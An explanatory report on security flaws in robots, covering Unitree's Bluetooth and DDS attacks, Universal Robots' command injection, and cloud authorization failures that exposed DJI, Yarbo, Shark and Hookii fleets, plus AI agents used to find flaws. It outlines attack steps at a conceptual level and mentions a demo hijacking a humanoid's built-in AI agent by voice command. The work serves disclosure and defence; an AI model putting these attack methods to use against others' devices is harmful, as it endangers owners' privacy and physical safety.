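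*Ransomware experiment shows the dangers of hacking robots* (Gant News, 2018) describes how researchers entered a NAO robot through an undocumented function that accepted commands over the network. They altered the robot's behaviour, disrupted its factory reset and made it demand bitcoin. They could also make it utter threats. Ordinary ransomware relies on the victim needing the encrypted data, but robots like this store little of value, so attackers would instead demand money to get them working again.

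A victim might well pay the ransom, because repairs are slow. When the researchers' own robot broke down during the work, they had to ship it to the United States and wait a couple of weeks. IOActive says in *Robots Want Bitcoins too!* (2018) that it told SoftBank about the function in January 2017 and knew of no fix 14 months later.

### The 2026 flaw in PolyScope 5

Universal Robots' arms run on software called PolyScope, which includes the Dashboard Server, a network service for tasks such as starting and stopping programs. IOActive exploited the server's missing password check in 2017. The CVE catalogue of software flaws listed the same problem in 2020 as CVE-2020-10265, and Vulners' *CVE-2020-10265* says a stranger could, among other things, shut down the robot and reset its safety system. In *Week of Universal Robots bugs exposing insecurity*, the security vendor Alias Robotics accused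 Universal Robots of knowingly ignoring such reports, including Alias's own from 2019.

Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty then found a worse flaw in the service. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), an advisory of 11 May, explains that the Dashboard Server passed text from the network to the operating system without neutralizing characters with a special meaning there, so the system could execute part of the text as a command. This lets an attacker run code on the controller remotely without a password. The flaw scores 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1 and 9.3 under version 4.0.

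The attack works only if someone has enabled the Dashboard Server and the attacker can reach its port. Company firewalls usually block direct access from the internet, but TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* points out that an infected computer on the same factory network would be enough.

Version 5.25.1 of PolyScope fixes the flaw. Owners who can't update at once can turn the service off or restrict it to trusted computers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had no reports of exploitation when the maker published its advisory, although CISA's assessment in GCVE's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) rates an attack as easy to automate. The advisories from CISA and the maker don't support a contrary statement in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911* (2026), a database entry updated on 31 May.

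### Stopped factories and idle robots

Criminals have found that ransomware is a simpler way to stop factory robots. On 31 August 2025, attackers hit the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) with ransomware designed to encrypt its main servers and their backups. Within hours the company shut down its systems, which prevented the attackers from taking over its whole network but halted factories in England, Slovakia, Brazil, India and China. Production stopped for five weeks and returned to normal only in mid-November, according to *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack* (Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, 2026).

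Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* (2025) reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body funded by the insurance industry, put the damage at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organizations. The attackers never demanded money. Goldman and colleagues cite sources that attribute the attack to a Russian group, but investigators have not determined whether the Russian state was involved.

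The public evidence suggests that JLR's robots were idle rather than hacked. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), dated 2 September, describes the shutdown as the company's own precaution. The first systems JLR reported restoring, on 25 September, handled invoices and spare parts. Goldman and colleagues mention servers and backups but no robots. This does not quite prove that the attackers left factory equipment alone. In October the Cyber Monitoring Centre warned that its estimate could rise if the attack had significantly affected operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes.

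The Japanese electricity meter maker Osaki Electric reacted in the same way in November 2026. On the morning of 17 November, it found encrypted data on its servers. To contain the damage, it turned off production systems at one of its own sites and at two subsidiaries, which left it unable to make or ship smart meters. Three days later, it had no date for restarting, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Japanese police received 123 reports of ransomware in the first half of 2026, a record for a half-year, and about 30% came from manufacturers.

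Manufacturers are good targets for ransomware because every hour of downtime costs them money. TechTarget's *Ransomware hammers manufacturing sector* cites a survey by the security firm Sophos in which just over half of manufacturing victims paid the ransom in 2025, and the median payment was $1 million. Criminals have little reason to study a robot controller if encrypting ordinary servers stops the same production line.

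Some attackers target the equipment itself. In October 2026 someone attacked the networked refrigeration controllers of several French supermarket chains. Mathur (2026) writes in *From supermarkets to airports* that temperatures reportedly reached 50 °C in places, spoiling food and starting fires. The attackers and their aim are unknown. The case did not involve robots, but it shows that an attack can make networked industrial equipment damage its surroundings as well as stop it from working.

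### Network segmentation

The usual protection is network segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and placing a firewall between them that allows only listed connections. A scheduling server may send jobs to the robots, for example, while an office computer has no route to them. An intruder who gets in when an employee opens an infected e-mail can then attack other office machines but cannot reach a robot's Dashboard Server. Without segmentation, an analyst quoted by TechTarget says, an intruder who crosses from the office network to the factory network often finds the doors "wide open".

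Factories favour firewalls because updating a robot is difficult. An update can interrupt production or introduce new errors, so owners put it off, and robots stay in service so long that some known flaws are never fixed. A firewall requires no change to the robot and also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. PolyScope's maker recommends isolating robots from business networks if they cannot be updated immediately.

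Segmentation fails when there is a way around the firewall. Quarta and colleagues found that supposedly isolated robot networks could often still be reached over the internet or through the robot maker's service router. Some of these routers use a mobile network, and if the maker configures it badly, all its customers' factories can reach one another, as Jeeps once could over Sprint's network. A contractor can also bypass the firewall by plugging into the control cabinet.

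The method also does not help a robot that needs instructions from a server that is down. It can limit how much a company has to shut off, but JLR's robot arms would still have needed working production systems.

Quarta and colleagues therefore advise makers not to trust the factory network, or even the robot's own components. Controllers should accept only signed firmware and settings. The operator should have to confirm a dangerous change of mode on a switch wired directly to the controller, so that a false message on the pendant is not enough.

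## Unitree's walking robots: Bluetooth flaws that can spread between machines

A firewall can protect a factory arm, which stays in one place and communicates by cable, but walking robots move among strangers, and many accept their first instructions by radio. The best-documented flaws in such radio connections are in robots made by Unitree, a company founded in Hangzhou, China, in 2016. It sells the four-legged Go2 and B2 and two humanoids, the H1 and the G1, which costs about $20,000. Researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because they can afford its robots, so the number of flaws found in them is only weak evidence that other makers' robots are safer.

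### UniPwn

The owner of a new Unitree robot connects it to Wi-Fi by sending the network's name and password from a phone over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range, low-power radio link. On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack on this setup process. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the Go2, B2, G1 and H1 as affected and calls UniPwn the first major public attack on a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

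The attack combined three errors. Unitree encrypted the Bluetooth messages but built the same key into every robot, so anyone who extracted it from one could communicate with all of them. Makris had already posted the key on X in July. To pass the identity check, a stranger only had to use that key to encrypt a fixed word, which was also the same on every robot. Finally, the robot passed the Wi-Fi name and password to its operating system without checking them, so a stranger could enter a command instead and the robot would execute it with root access. This is command injection, the type of error Vera Mens later found in Universal Robots' PolyScope.

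INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that the command injection affected four models because their firmware derives from the same code. It rates the flaw's severity 7.3 out of 10, assuming that the attacker has already logged in. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the group of security researchers that disclosed the flaw, calls this assumption somewhat misleading because the identity check was so easy to pass.

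Makris and Finisterre described UniPwn as wormable, meaning that an infected robot could find and take over other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range. This is plausible because the infected robot would already have the key and would not need an internet connection. However, the demonstration they published only restarted a robot, and neither IEEE Spectrum nor AHA! mentions a test in which one robot infected another.

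Police forces were among the users at risk. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to warn police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but that they ignored him. AHA! imagined a hostage-taker seizing control of a police robot and walking it back towards others of its kind, though nobody has reported such a case.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to AHA!'s chronology, the company indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years, and it stopped answering the same month. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them out. AHA! checked on 7 October and found that recent updates did not remove the command injection.

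Judging by the attack that another researcher published in 2026, Unitree has redesigned at least part of the G1's Bluetooth login, so that later firmware no longer relies on one shared key. That attack does not show whether the Go2, B2 and H1 received the same repair. In 2025 Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. He added that owners would have to hack the robots to secure them properly.

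### The data the G1 sent

Alias Robotics had meanwhile audited the G1. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) describes examining the robot's files and encryption and observing its software as it ran. Unitree had encrypted the configuration files with two layers of its own design. But the keys never changed, so an attacker with a copy of the files could take their time working on them away from the robot. Cryptographers generally expect a system to remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public, and Unitree's encryption did not meet that standard.

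The audit drew more attention for its findings about the robot's network traffic. Every 300 seconds, the G1 sent reports on its sensors and internal services to two outside servers without notifying its operator. It kept both connections open and restored them automatically if they failed. Alias Robotics measured 1.03 megabits per second on one connection and 0.39 on the other. At those rates, the robot would send about 15 gigabytes a day.

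IEEE Spectrum says the servers are in China and that the data could include sound, images and maps of the surroundings, though robots with microphones and an open connection do not necessarily transmit the sound they pick up. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports the firm's broader conclusion that the G1 can be used for espionage and cyberattacks. This is a judgement about what someone could do with the robot, not evidence that anyone has spied with it.

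Unitree disputed the description. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw update imminent* (2025) reports the company's position that its robots work offline by default, that connected ones send only a serial number and their health status, and that the servers are in Singapore or the customer's own region. This is hard to reconcile with the traffic Alias Robotics measured, because a serial number and a health report would not need more than a megabit per second, though the measurement may have caught a short peak. Alias Robotics also benefits when buyers worry about robot security. Another laboratory could settle much of the dispute by recording a G1's traffic for a few weeks, which would also help governments considering restrictions on Chinese robots.

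### Why anyone on the network could command a Go2

In October 2025, the researcher Olivier Laflamme and a colleague known as Ruikai bought a Go2. Two days after it arrived, they found a way to take control of it. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) traces the flaw, CVE-2026-27509, to the robot's middleware.

The Go2's programs exchange messages through DDS, the standard underlying ROS 2. DDS automatically connects programs, including those on other computers on the same network. An optional security extension requires each participant to prove its identity with a certificate. Without it, a stranger's laptop on the network can join in the same way as the robot's own planning software. A car's CAN bus has a similar weakness, but an attacker on the robot's Wi-Fi network doesn't need physical access to any wiring.

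On the Go2, a stranger on the network could install programs as well as forge movement commands. Unitree lets owners build small programs from ready-made blocks and assign them to buttons on the handheld controller. These programs reach the robot as DDS messages, which anyone on the network could send. The robot stored the program and ran it with root access when somebody pressed the button, and the assignment survived a restart. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) lists the cause as missing authentication and gives the flaw a score of 8.5.

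The attacker still has to get onto the robot's network and wait for someone to press the right button. The need for a button press is a weak safeguard, because people operate the robot by pressing buttons.

Unitree's first fix, firmware version 1.1.11 for the ordinary Go2, stopped the original attack by hiding the relevant topics but left the vulnerable program in place. On the day they learned this, Laflamme and Ruikai reached the same program by altering the saved actions in Unitree's Android app. This second flaw is CVE-2026-27510. According to Laflamme, Unitree fixed it in version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 and began to vet the scripts that users share in its online marketplace.

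The education version, the Go2 EDU, will probably keep the DDS flaw. Laflamme's explanation is that universities and laboratories buy the EDU to send it their own commands. They could do this without leaving the robot open to everyone on the network if the owner held the certificates and issued them to the computers meant to control the robot.

By then Unitree was handling vulnerability reports better. It opened an official channel for them in November 2025, and Laflamme praised its security staff as prompt and professional, though he thought there were too few of them. In one serious lapse, somebody passed on the technical report he had given only to Unitree, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X while the flaws were still unpatched. The researcher removed the post when asked, and Laflamme believes it was an honest mistake.

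Firmware updates had a separate weakness. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that attackers can obtain the key material that protects Unitree's update files, so they could alter an update and a robot would accept it. This appeared to affect every model on sale in February 2026. Encryption alone is inadequate because a robot must contain the means to decrypt its updates, and anyone who takes the robot apart can find it. A digital signature avoids this problem because the robot needs only a public key to check it, while the secret signing key stays with the manufacturer. An attacker would still have to deliver the altered file, and no method of inserting one into Unitree's update process was public at the time.

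### UniBLEed

On 27 August 2026 Laflamme published UniBLEed, after about three months' work on the G1. It describes two ways to gain root access to the computer that controls the robot's motors, camera and speaker. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in a Russian security magazine, lists the affected robots as the G1 EDU with firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots.

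One attack, CVE-2026-76639, works over the local network. The G1's chatbot accepts uploaded documents as background knowledge but did not check their file names properly, so an attacker could place a file outside the intended folder (path traversal). Another service on the robot then ran whatever was in the new location with root access, without checking it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) adds that the robot passed messages from the network to its DDS middleware without authentication, much as the Go2 did.

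The other attack, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth and involves errors in several parts of Unitree's system.

| Part of the system | Type of error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth link | Missing authentication | A stranger could request the robot's key, in encrypted form |
| Unitree's servers | Missing ownership check | The servers decrypted the key for any Unitree account |
| Wi-Fi set-up | Unchecked input | The robot could be made to join the attacker's network |
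| Bluetooth program | Buffer overflow | Excess data overwrote nearby memory and led to root access |

The encrypted key was an improvement on UniPwn. Only Unitree's servers could decrypt it, so it should have been useless to a stranger who requested it over Bluetooth. However, the servers checked only that the requester had a Unitree account, which was free, and not whether the account was linked to that robot, so a stranger could still get the key decrypted. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's view that Unitree seems to have relied on this step as its security boundary.

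The buffer overflow was harder to exploit because the robot's operating system places programs at random memory addresses. Laflamme used the chatbot flaw, which is independent of the overflow, to find the Bluetooth program's address.

Under CVSS version 4.0, the network attack scores 8.7, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists the Bluetooth attack at 7.7. The possibility of infecting the next robot does not raise a CVSS base score, so the Bluetooth attack can score lower even though it may spread and can start without access to the robot's network.

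An intruder with root access could listen through the robot's microphones, watch through its camera or replace its object-recognition models. Laflamme was more worried that an intruder could switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). Bao and colleagues made a G1 collide by sending it ordinary requests while its safety filter was running, but an intruder with root access would not need to work around the filter.

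### The evidence that the attack spreads

Laflamme tested the spread on two G1 robots in one room. After he compromised the first, it attacked the second over Bluetooth. This is better evidence than UniPwn's published demonstration because he tried the step from robot to robot. His test did not show how far an infection would travel among dozens of robots with different firmware, in different rooms, some of them switched off. Paganini suggests that a warehouse or campus full of G1s could be at risk, which is a reasonable but untested inference.

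The worm in this test also depended on Unitree's servers, because each robot had its own key and the infected robot had to obtain the next one's key through them. Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, which stopped the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), an attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. A laboratory that has registered all its robots to one account might therefore still be exposed if someone steals that account's password.

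Unitree could not have stopped UniPwn in the same way, because every robot already contained the shared key. Giving each robot its own key made the company's servers a weak point, but it also gave Unitree one place to block the worm, as Sprint had done for the Jeeps.

A Chinese security company, DARKNAVY, demonstrated another kind of spread in December 2025 at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai. According to press reports, its researchers used spoken commands to take over a Unitree humanoid through a flaw in its built-in AI agent. That robot then passed the attack over a short-range radio link to a second robot that was not connected to the internet. On command, a hijacked robot knocked over a dummy on the stage. The audience could not see how much the researchers had prepared the robots beforehand, so the demonstration is weaker evidence than a written account that others can reproduce.

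### Which flaws has Unitree fixed?

The cloud repair is the best established of the repairs. The chronology Paganini quotes dates it to between 1 July and 6 August 2026, roughly two months after Laflamme discovered the flaw. It protects owners without their having to do anything, but it does not stop the attack over the local network, which never involved Unitree's servers.

It is less certain whether the firmware has been fixed. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm any version that fixed either flaw. Xakep wrote on 2 September that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not announced whether the public firmware included them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published on 4 December, cites Laflamme as saying that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, though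 he has not tested it himself. HOL's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* (2026), a summary of the public record last checked on 11 October, still listed no fix.

Owners of a G1 EDU should install version 1.5.5.0 or later because it is the only candidate fix, but they cannot yet be sure that it closes both attack routes. It is also unconfirmed whether the ordinary G1 (sold as a separate model) or Unitree's other robots have the same flaws.

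Unitree paid Laflamme a $5,000 reward in August, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that his rewards totaled $6,700. He described the cooperation as close to ideal. In the summer of 2025, by contrast, the company stopped answering Makris and Finisterre.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026), a security vendor's page dated 24 October, describes another command injection flaw in the Go2, with a severity score of 9.4. The flaw affects versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. An AI-generated note on the page recommends version 1.1.11.5 as the official fix, but the page's table of affected software lists no fixed version, so the note is not good evidence that a fix exists.

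There is no public evidence that criminals have used any of these flaws. Radical Notion's *Unitree Vulnerabilities* lists 13 CVE entries for the company since 2022, excluding UniBLEed and the October flaw. None of the 13 is in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, although working attack code is public for 10 of them. The catalogue includes only attacks that someone has noticed and reported, and few robot dog owners are likely to check the software for intruders.

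### The Ghost Robotics Vision 60

More expensive robots can have equally basic flaws. The Vision 60, made by the American company Ghost Robotics, is a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. An INCIBE advisory, summarized by Modern Robotics & A.I., describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app, all rated high severity. The Spanish researchers Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio found them.

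The first, CVE-2026-12989, is a missing login. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page, watch through its cameras, steer it, change its sensor settings or trigger the emergency stop. The cause is much the same as in the Go2. The robot accepts commands from anyone with access to its network.

The other two flaws affect who controls the robot during a mission. CVE-2026-12990 could let someone with a modified app join a live session without the real operator noticing. CVE-2026-12991 would let an attacker between the operator and the robot on the local network cut the operator off and keep them from regaining control. For a patrol robot, this may be worse than a crash because the operator cannot call it back or stop it.

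An attacker must first get onto the robot's Wi-Fi network, and these flaws do not provide a way to do that. There are also no reports of an attack on a Vision 60 in use. But INCIBE's advisory lists no solution, so for now operators must keep strangers off that network, including when the robot is patrolling near the people it is meant to guard against.

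## Household and garden robots: whole fleets exposed through the maker's servers

Robot vacuums and lawn mowers stay connected to their makers' servers so that owners can start them remotely. Keeping strangers off the Wi-Fi therefore protects these machines much less than it protects a patrol robot. In 2026, researchers and one hobbyist showed that they could reach other people's machines through the servers of four makers.

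### How one owner can reach another's vacuum

A server should check both who is connecting (authentication) and what that person or device is allowed to do (authorization). If it checks only identity, anyone with a valid login could gain access to other customers' robots.

Suppose Anna owns vacuum 1001 and Ben, in another country, owns vacuum 1002. Both vacuums connect to the maker's message broker, a server that passes messages between robots and apps. Each vacuum sends its map and battery level under a topic that contains its serial number, and receives commands under another. MQTT, a messaging standard common in household devices, works this way.

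When Anna opens the app, it sends a digital token that proves she is a customer. The broker accepts the token, and the app requests messages from vacuum 1001. The broker should then check which devices belong to Anna and refuse requests for any others. If the maker left out this step, Anna can request messages from 1002 instead and receive the floor plan of Ben's home. She can also send 1002 a command, which Ben's vacuum will carry out because it came through the maker's broker. She doesn't need to guess Ben's serial number, because MQTT allows a single request for all topics, and the messages she receives contain the serial numbers.

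Ben's only defense is to disconnect his vacuum. A stronger password would not help, because Anna logged in with her own. Encrypting messages to and from the broker would not help either, because the broker delivers them to Anna in readable form.

A maker can get the same result by putting one password in every unit, much as Unitree put one Bluetooth key in every robot. The broker then cannot tell the robots apart. Each robot needs its own password, but that alone is not enough. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7368 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of flaws, a single stolen login could still open a maker's whole fleet if there are no limits for each device.

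### DJI Romo: 6,700 vacuums in nine minutes

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday rental company, gained access to everyone else's DJI Romo vacuums while trying to steer his own with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work out how the vacuum communicated with the servers of DJI, the Chinese drone maker, and extracted the token that proved he owned his machine. Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* explains that the servers accepted him as a legitimate customer but did not restrict him to his own device.

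Azdoufal demonstrated this to a reporter on 10 February 2026. According to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, his laptop catalogued 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries within nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 messages. Including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, the total was over 10,000 devices. With only the serial number of a vacuum belonging to the reporter's colleague, he could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he retrieved an accurate floor plan of the home.

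The flaw allowed access to live cameras and microphones, and Azdoufal says he had tried this with a friend. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the result as accidental command of a global surveillance network. By the time of the demonstration, however, DJI had blocked Azdoufal from steering other people's vacuums or using their cameras, so the reporter saw maps and status messages from thousands of homes but live video only from Azdoufal's own.

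DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January. It installed a first fix on its servers on 8 February. About half an hour before the reporter watched thousands of vacuums appear on Azdoufal's map, DJI told The Verge that the matter was resolved, but the fix had not reached every server. A second update on 10 February completed it, and by the next morning Azdoufal could no longer reach any robots, including his own. Owners did not have to do anything.

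It is slightly less clear whether anyone misused the flaw. DJI first told The Verge that nearly all the activity came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI's later account, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, reports no evidence of misuse and does not mention the exceptions. It also lists three security certifications for the Romo, without dates. If the Romo already had them in January, the certifiers either missed the flaw or did not examine the servers.

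Azdoufal said in February that DJI had left other flaws unfixed, including one that let owners view their own video without the security PIN. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI promised him $30,000 for one of his discoveries, without specifying which.

### Yarbo: one password for every mower

A hijacked lawn mower can injure someone, a danger beyond the privacy risk of a vacuum with a camera. Yarbo's garden robots weigh about 200 pounds (91 kg), cost about $5,000 and can mow lawns or clear snow. Andreas Makris, who had earlier helped expose the Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's robots, found that every Yarbo had the same root password. Owners could change it, but the next firmware update changed it back, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

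The password was dangerous because Yarbo had also built a remote login into every robot so that its engineers could diagnose faults. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) describes this login as an undocumented backdoor (a hidden way into a computer, not behaviour planted in a learned model) that survived a factory reset. With both the login and the password, an attacker anywhere on the internet could take full control of a robot. The messages on Yarbo's broker showed which robots existed and where they were.

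Hollister (2026), in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, reports that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 robots worldwide. WFMD, an American radio station, reports roughly 6,000 affected robots. Neither figure is a count of robots that Makris took over. To check the data behind the map, Hollister drove to a house in California where Makris had located a mower. He saw the machine in the garden and later confirmed with its owner that the Wi-Fi passwords Makris had obtained were correct.

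With another owner's permission, Hollister then lay down in front of a mower while Makris steered it from Germany. They left the blades off and ran it in reverse so that its tracks would reach him first. The mower climbed onto his chest and pinned him until Makris backed it away. This showed that a person thousands of miles away could drive the mower into someone and that it would not stop by itself. They did not test Makris's further claim that an attacker could remotely cancel the emergency stop.

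Makris contacted Yarbo on 12 April 2026. He published his findings on 7 May, before the company had fixed the flaws, because Yarbo had assured him that the robots were secure and that only its engineers would use the remote login. The company's co-founder, Kenneth Kohlmann, then conceded that the core findings were accurate. He said in a company statement (Yarbo, 2026) that Yarbo had temporarily disabled the remote connections and reset the root passwords.

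CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory of 11 June, covers two flaws reported by Markus Lassfolk of the security firm Truesec. The app contained a broker password shared by all users (CVSS 9.8), and the broker set no limits on individual users or devices (8.1). CISA knew of no attacks that exploited these flaws. In a later update, Yarbo announced that users and robots can now exchange messages only with devices they own or have permission to reach. Owners need firmware 3.13.11 and app version 3.18.6 for the full fix.

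Yarbo described its May reset of the shared root password as temporary and promised each robot its own password. Its later update covers only the credentials for the messaging system, so it is unclear whether Yarbo has permanently removed the shared root password.

### Shark: 674,000 replies

SharkNinja, an American company, gave each of its Shark vacuums a digital certificate, which is a better way to identify a device than a shared password, but did not limit what each certificate allowed. A researcher known as tokay0 used the certificate from one vacuum to send commands to another through Amazon's cloud service, which hosts Shark's system. The second vacuum executed them with root access, and he could watch live video from its camera. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a tester at the security firm Finite State who calls this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation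 failure".

Amazon divides its service into regions, and a certificate works only in its own region. Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. Of these, 673,816 (44%) replied to a probe of the command function. A reply suggests that a vacuum had the vulnerable function, but tokay0 ran his attack only on vacuums he had bought. CyberInsider's (2026) headline gave the number of vulnerable vacuums as "millions". That may be right, since Shark vacuums in other regions could have the same flaw, but nobody has counted them.

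SharkNinja received the report on 1 March 2026. According to tokay0, the company played down the severity and missed its own target date of 10 July, so he published on 13 July. SharkNinja fixed its server permissions on 20 July. Modern Robotics & A.I. knows of no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

Azdoufal, Makris and tokay0 all went public before the makers had finished their repairs, and all three makers finished or sped up the work soon afterwards. Publishing early is risky because criminals learn where to look while the robots are still exposed. But tokay0 had already waited more than four months for a repair, which SharkNinja then finished in a week.

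### Hookii: from one mower to 267

The smallest fleet had some of the most elementary errors. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined Hookii's Neomow robot mower. A debugging service on the robot gave anyone on the local network root access without a password. The robot also stored broker credentials shared by every Hookii mower, and the broker's administration page still accepted its default password. From there they listed 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

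The mower sent its GPS position every 30 seconds without encryption. It also stored 456 megabytes of 3D maps of the owner's property. It had its own mobile connection that the owner could not turn off, so putting it on a separate Wi-Fi network, the usual advice for household devices, would not have cut it off from the servers.

The broker's records also showed that an outside computer had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded 725 megabytes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues do not identify its user, who may have been a dealer, a curious customer or an intruder. They say they tried to notify Hookii before publishing, but they do not report that the flaws were fixed. They chose not to request CVE numbers because they consider the CVE system ineffective. Without these numbers, it is harder for owners to find out whether the flaws still exist.

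### Ecovacs: hijackings in people's homes

In the four cases so far, nobody has shown that an attacker harmed an owner. In 2024, however, hackers took over several Ecovacs vacuums in the United States, used them to chase pets and shouted racist insults through the loudspeakers, as The Verge recalls in its report on the Romo. The attackers seem to have wanted to frighten or amuse rather than make money. A burglar who collected floor plans and watched when people left home would be much harder to notice, so the known cases may not be representative.

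Researchers have found at least two weaknesses in Ecovacs robots. At the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed how an attacker could connect over Bluetooth and take over the robots' cameras and microphones. CISA's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums deterministic root password* (2025) records that the root passwords were generated from the model and serial number, so an attacker could calculate each robot's password. Neither finding establishes how the hijackers got in.

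South Korean government agencies tested robot vacuums in 2025 and found ways to view the camera of a Dreame model and steal photos from an Ecovacs and a Narwal. Samsung and LG vacuums received high marks, and a Roborock also did well.

### Does hacking a robot still require an expert?

The Hookii findings come from the March 2026 study in which an AI agent found 38 flaws in three consumer robots. Lucas Apa, a co-author of the study, also helped find the robot flaws that IOActive reported in 2017. Attackers once needed special knowledge of robots, he writes for IOActive, but "that barrier no longer exists".

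The agent, CAI, is a free program from Alias Robotics that uses language models to look for weaknesses. The researchers gave it no manuals or earlier research. CAI looked for network and radio connections, tested them and, where possible, wrote working attacks. The people guiding it intervened for safety reasons when it reached a maker's servers.

It found nine flaws in the Hookii mower, 12 in the Hypershell exoskeleton and 17 in the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot that clings to the glass by suction. The window cleaner accepted motor commands over Bluetooth without a password. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that someone up to 70 metres away could switch off the suction while the robot was on the glass.

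The total of 38 is somewhat high. The researchers found two of the exoskeleton's flaws by reading the app's code, but nobody produced a working attack. They inferred another flaw from a chip's usual settings, and saw a fourth only once. Two more are failures to respect privacy rights rather than software flaws. That leaves at most 32 confirmed software flaws, still a lot for three products.

The evidence on speed is weaker. The researchers report that the agent worked for about seven hours and estimate that human experts would need 33, but they acknowledge that their times are not controlled measurements. A proper comparison would give the same robots to similar teams with and without the agent. The closest the study comes to this is a test of the exoskeleton by an outside human team, which got similar results in about five hours. That result undermines the study's claim that finding such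 flaws used to require months of specialized research. Many of the flaws were missing or default passwords, which a competent tester looks for first.

The study also did not test whether a beginner could do the same, since the people guiding CAI worked in robot security. Supporting Apa's claim would require giving the agent to people without that background and recording how far they got.

Azdoufal's experience is better evidence on this point, although it is a single case. He can program but is not a security professional, and Claude Code did the reverse engineering for him. The AI only helped him build an app that could communicate with DJI's servers, however. Once the app connected, the servers sent it other people's data without further effort from him. His case suggests that AI lets an ordinary programmer find an elementary flaw, which matters a great deal because so many robots have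 them. It is weak evidence about harder attacks, such as Laflamme's on Unitree's G1.

### What the strongest models can find

Newer tests outside robotics show that AI models can also find flaws that are far from basic. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published results on logic bugs, errors that make a program do the wrong thing without crashing. Older automated tools often miss them because they mainly look for crashes. A missing authorization check is a logic bug, since the broker keeps running while it delivers Ben's map to Anna.

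Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models, given a program's code and no hints, found 11 of 21 known bugs. Some of these bugs may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the score. Claude also found new bugs, to which this objection does not apply. One let any user of a Mac gain root access, and another was in Caliptra, an open security design for chips. Developers have fixed both. Claude also found more than a hundred errors in the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run in the kernel.

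AI models can also turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which AI systems reproduced attacks on published flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. At that price, a criminal could afford to try every new entry in the CVE catalogue, so robots that go months without an update become riskier to own.

Defenders use the same models, and they have an advantage in finding the flaws described in this section. A robot maker has the code of its own servers, as Claude had the code in Anthropic's test, while an outsider usually has to probe the servers remotely. DJI or SharkNinja could therefore have a model look for missing authorization checks before a product goes on sale. Models can also write machine-checked proofs that software has certain security properties. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose defensive agents that would detect attacks on a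 robot and repair its flaws automatically, but they have not tested one. Alias Robotics already sells a defence product for robots and would benefit from demand for a new one.

Finding a flaw early helps owners only if the maker repairs it. Linux's maintainers were still working through their hundred or so errors in early December. SharkNinja only had to narrow the permissions on its own servers, a much smaller job, but took 20 weeks from the first report to do it.

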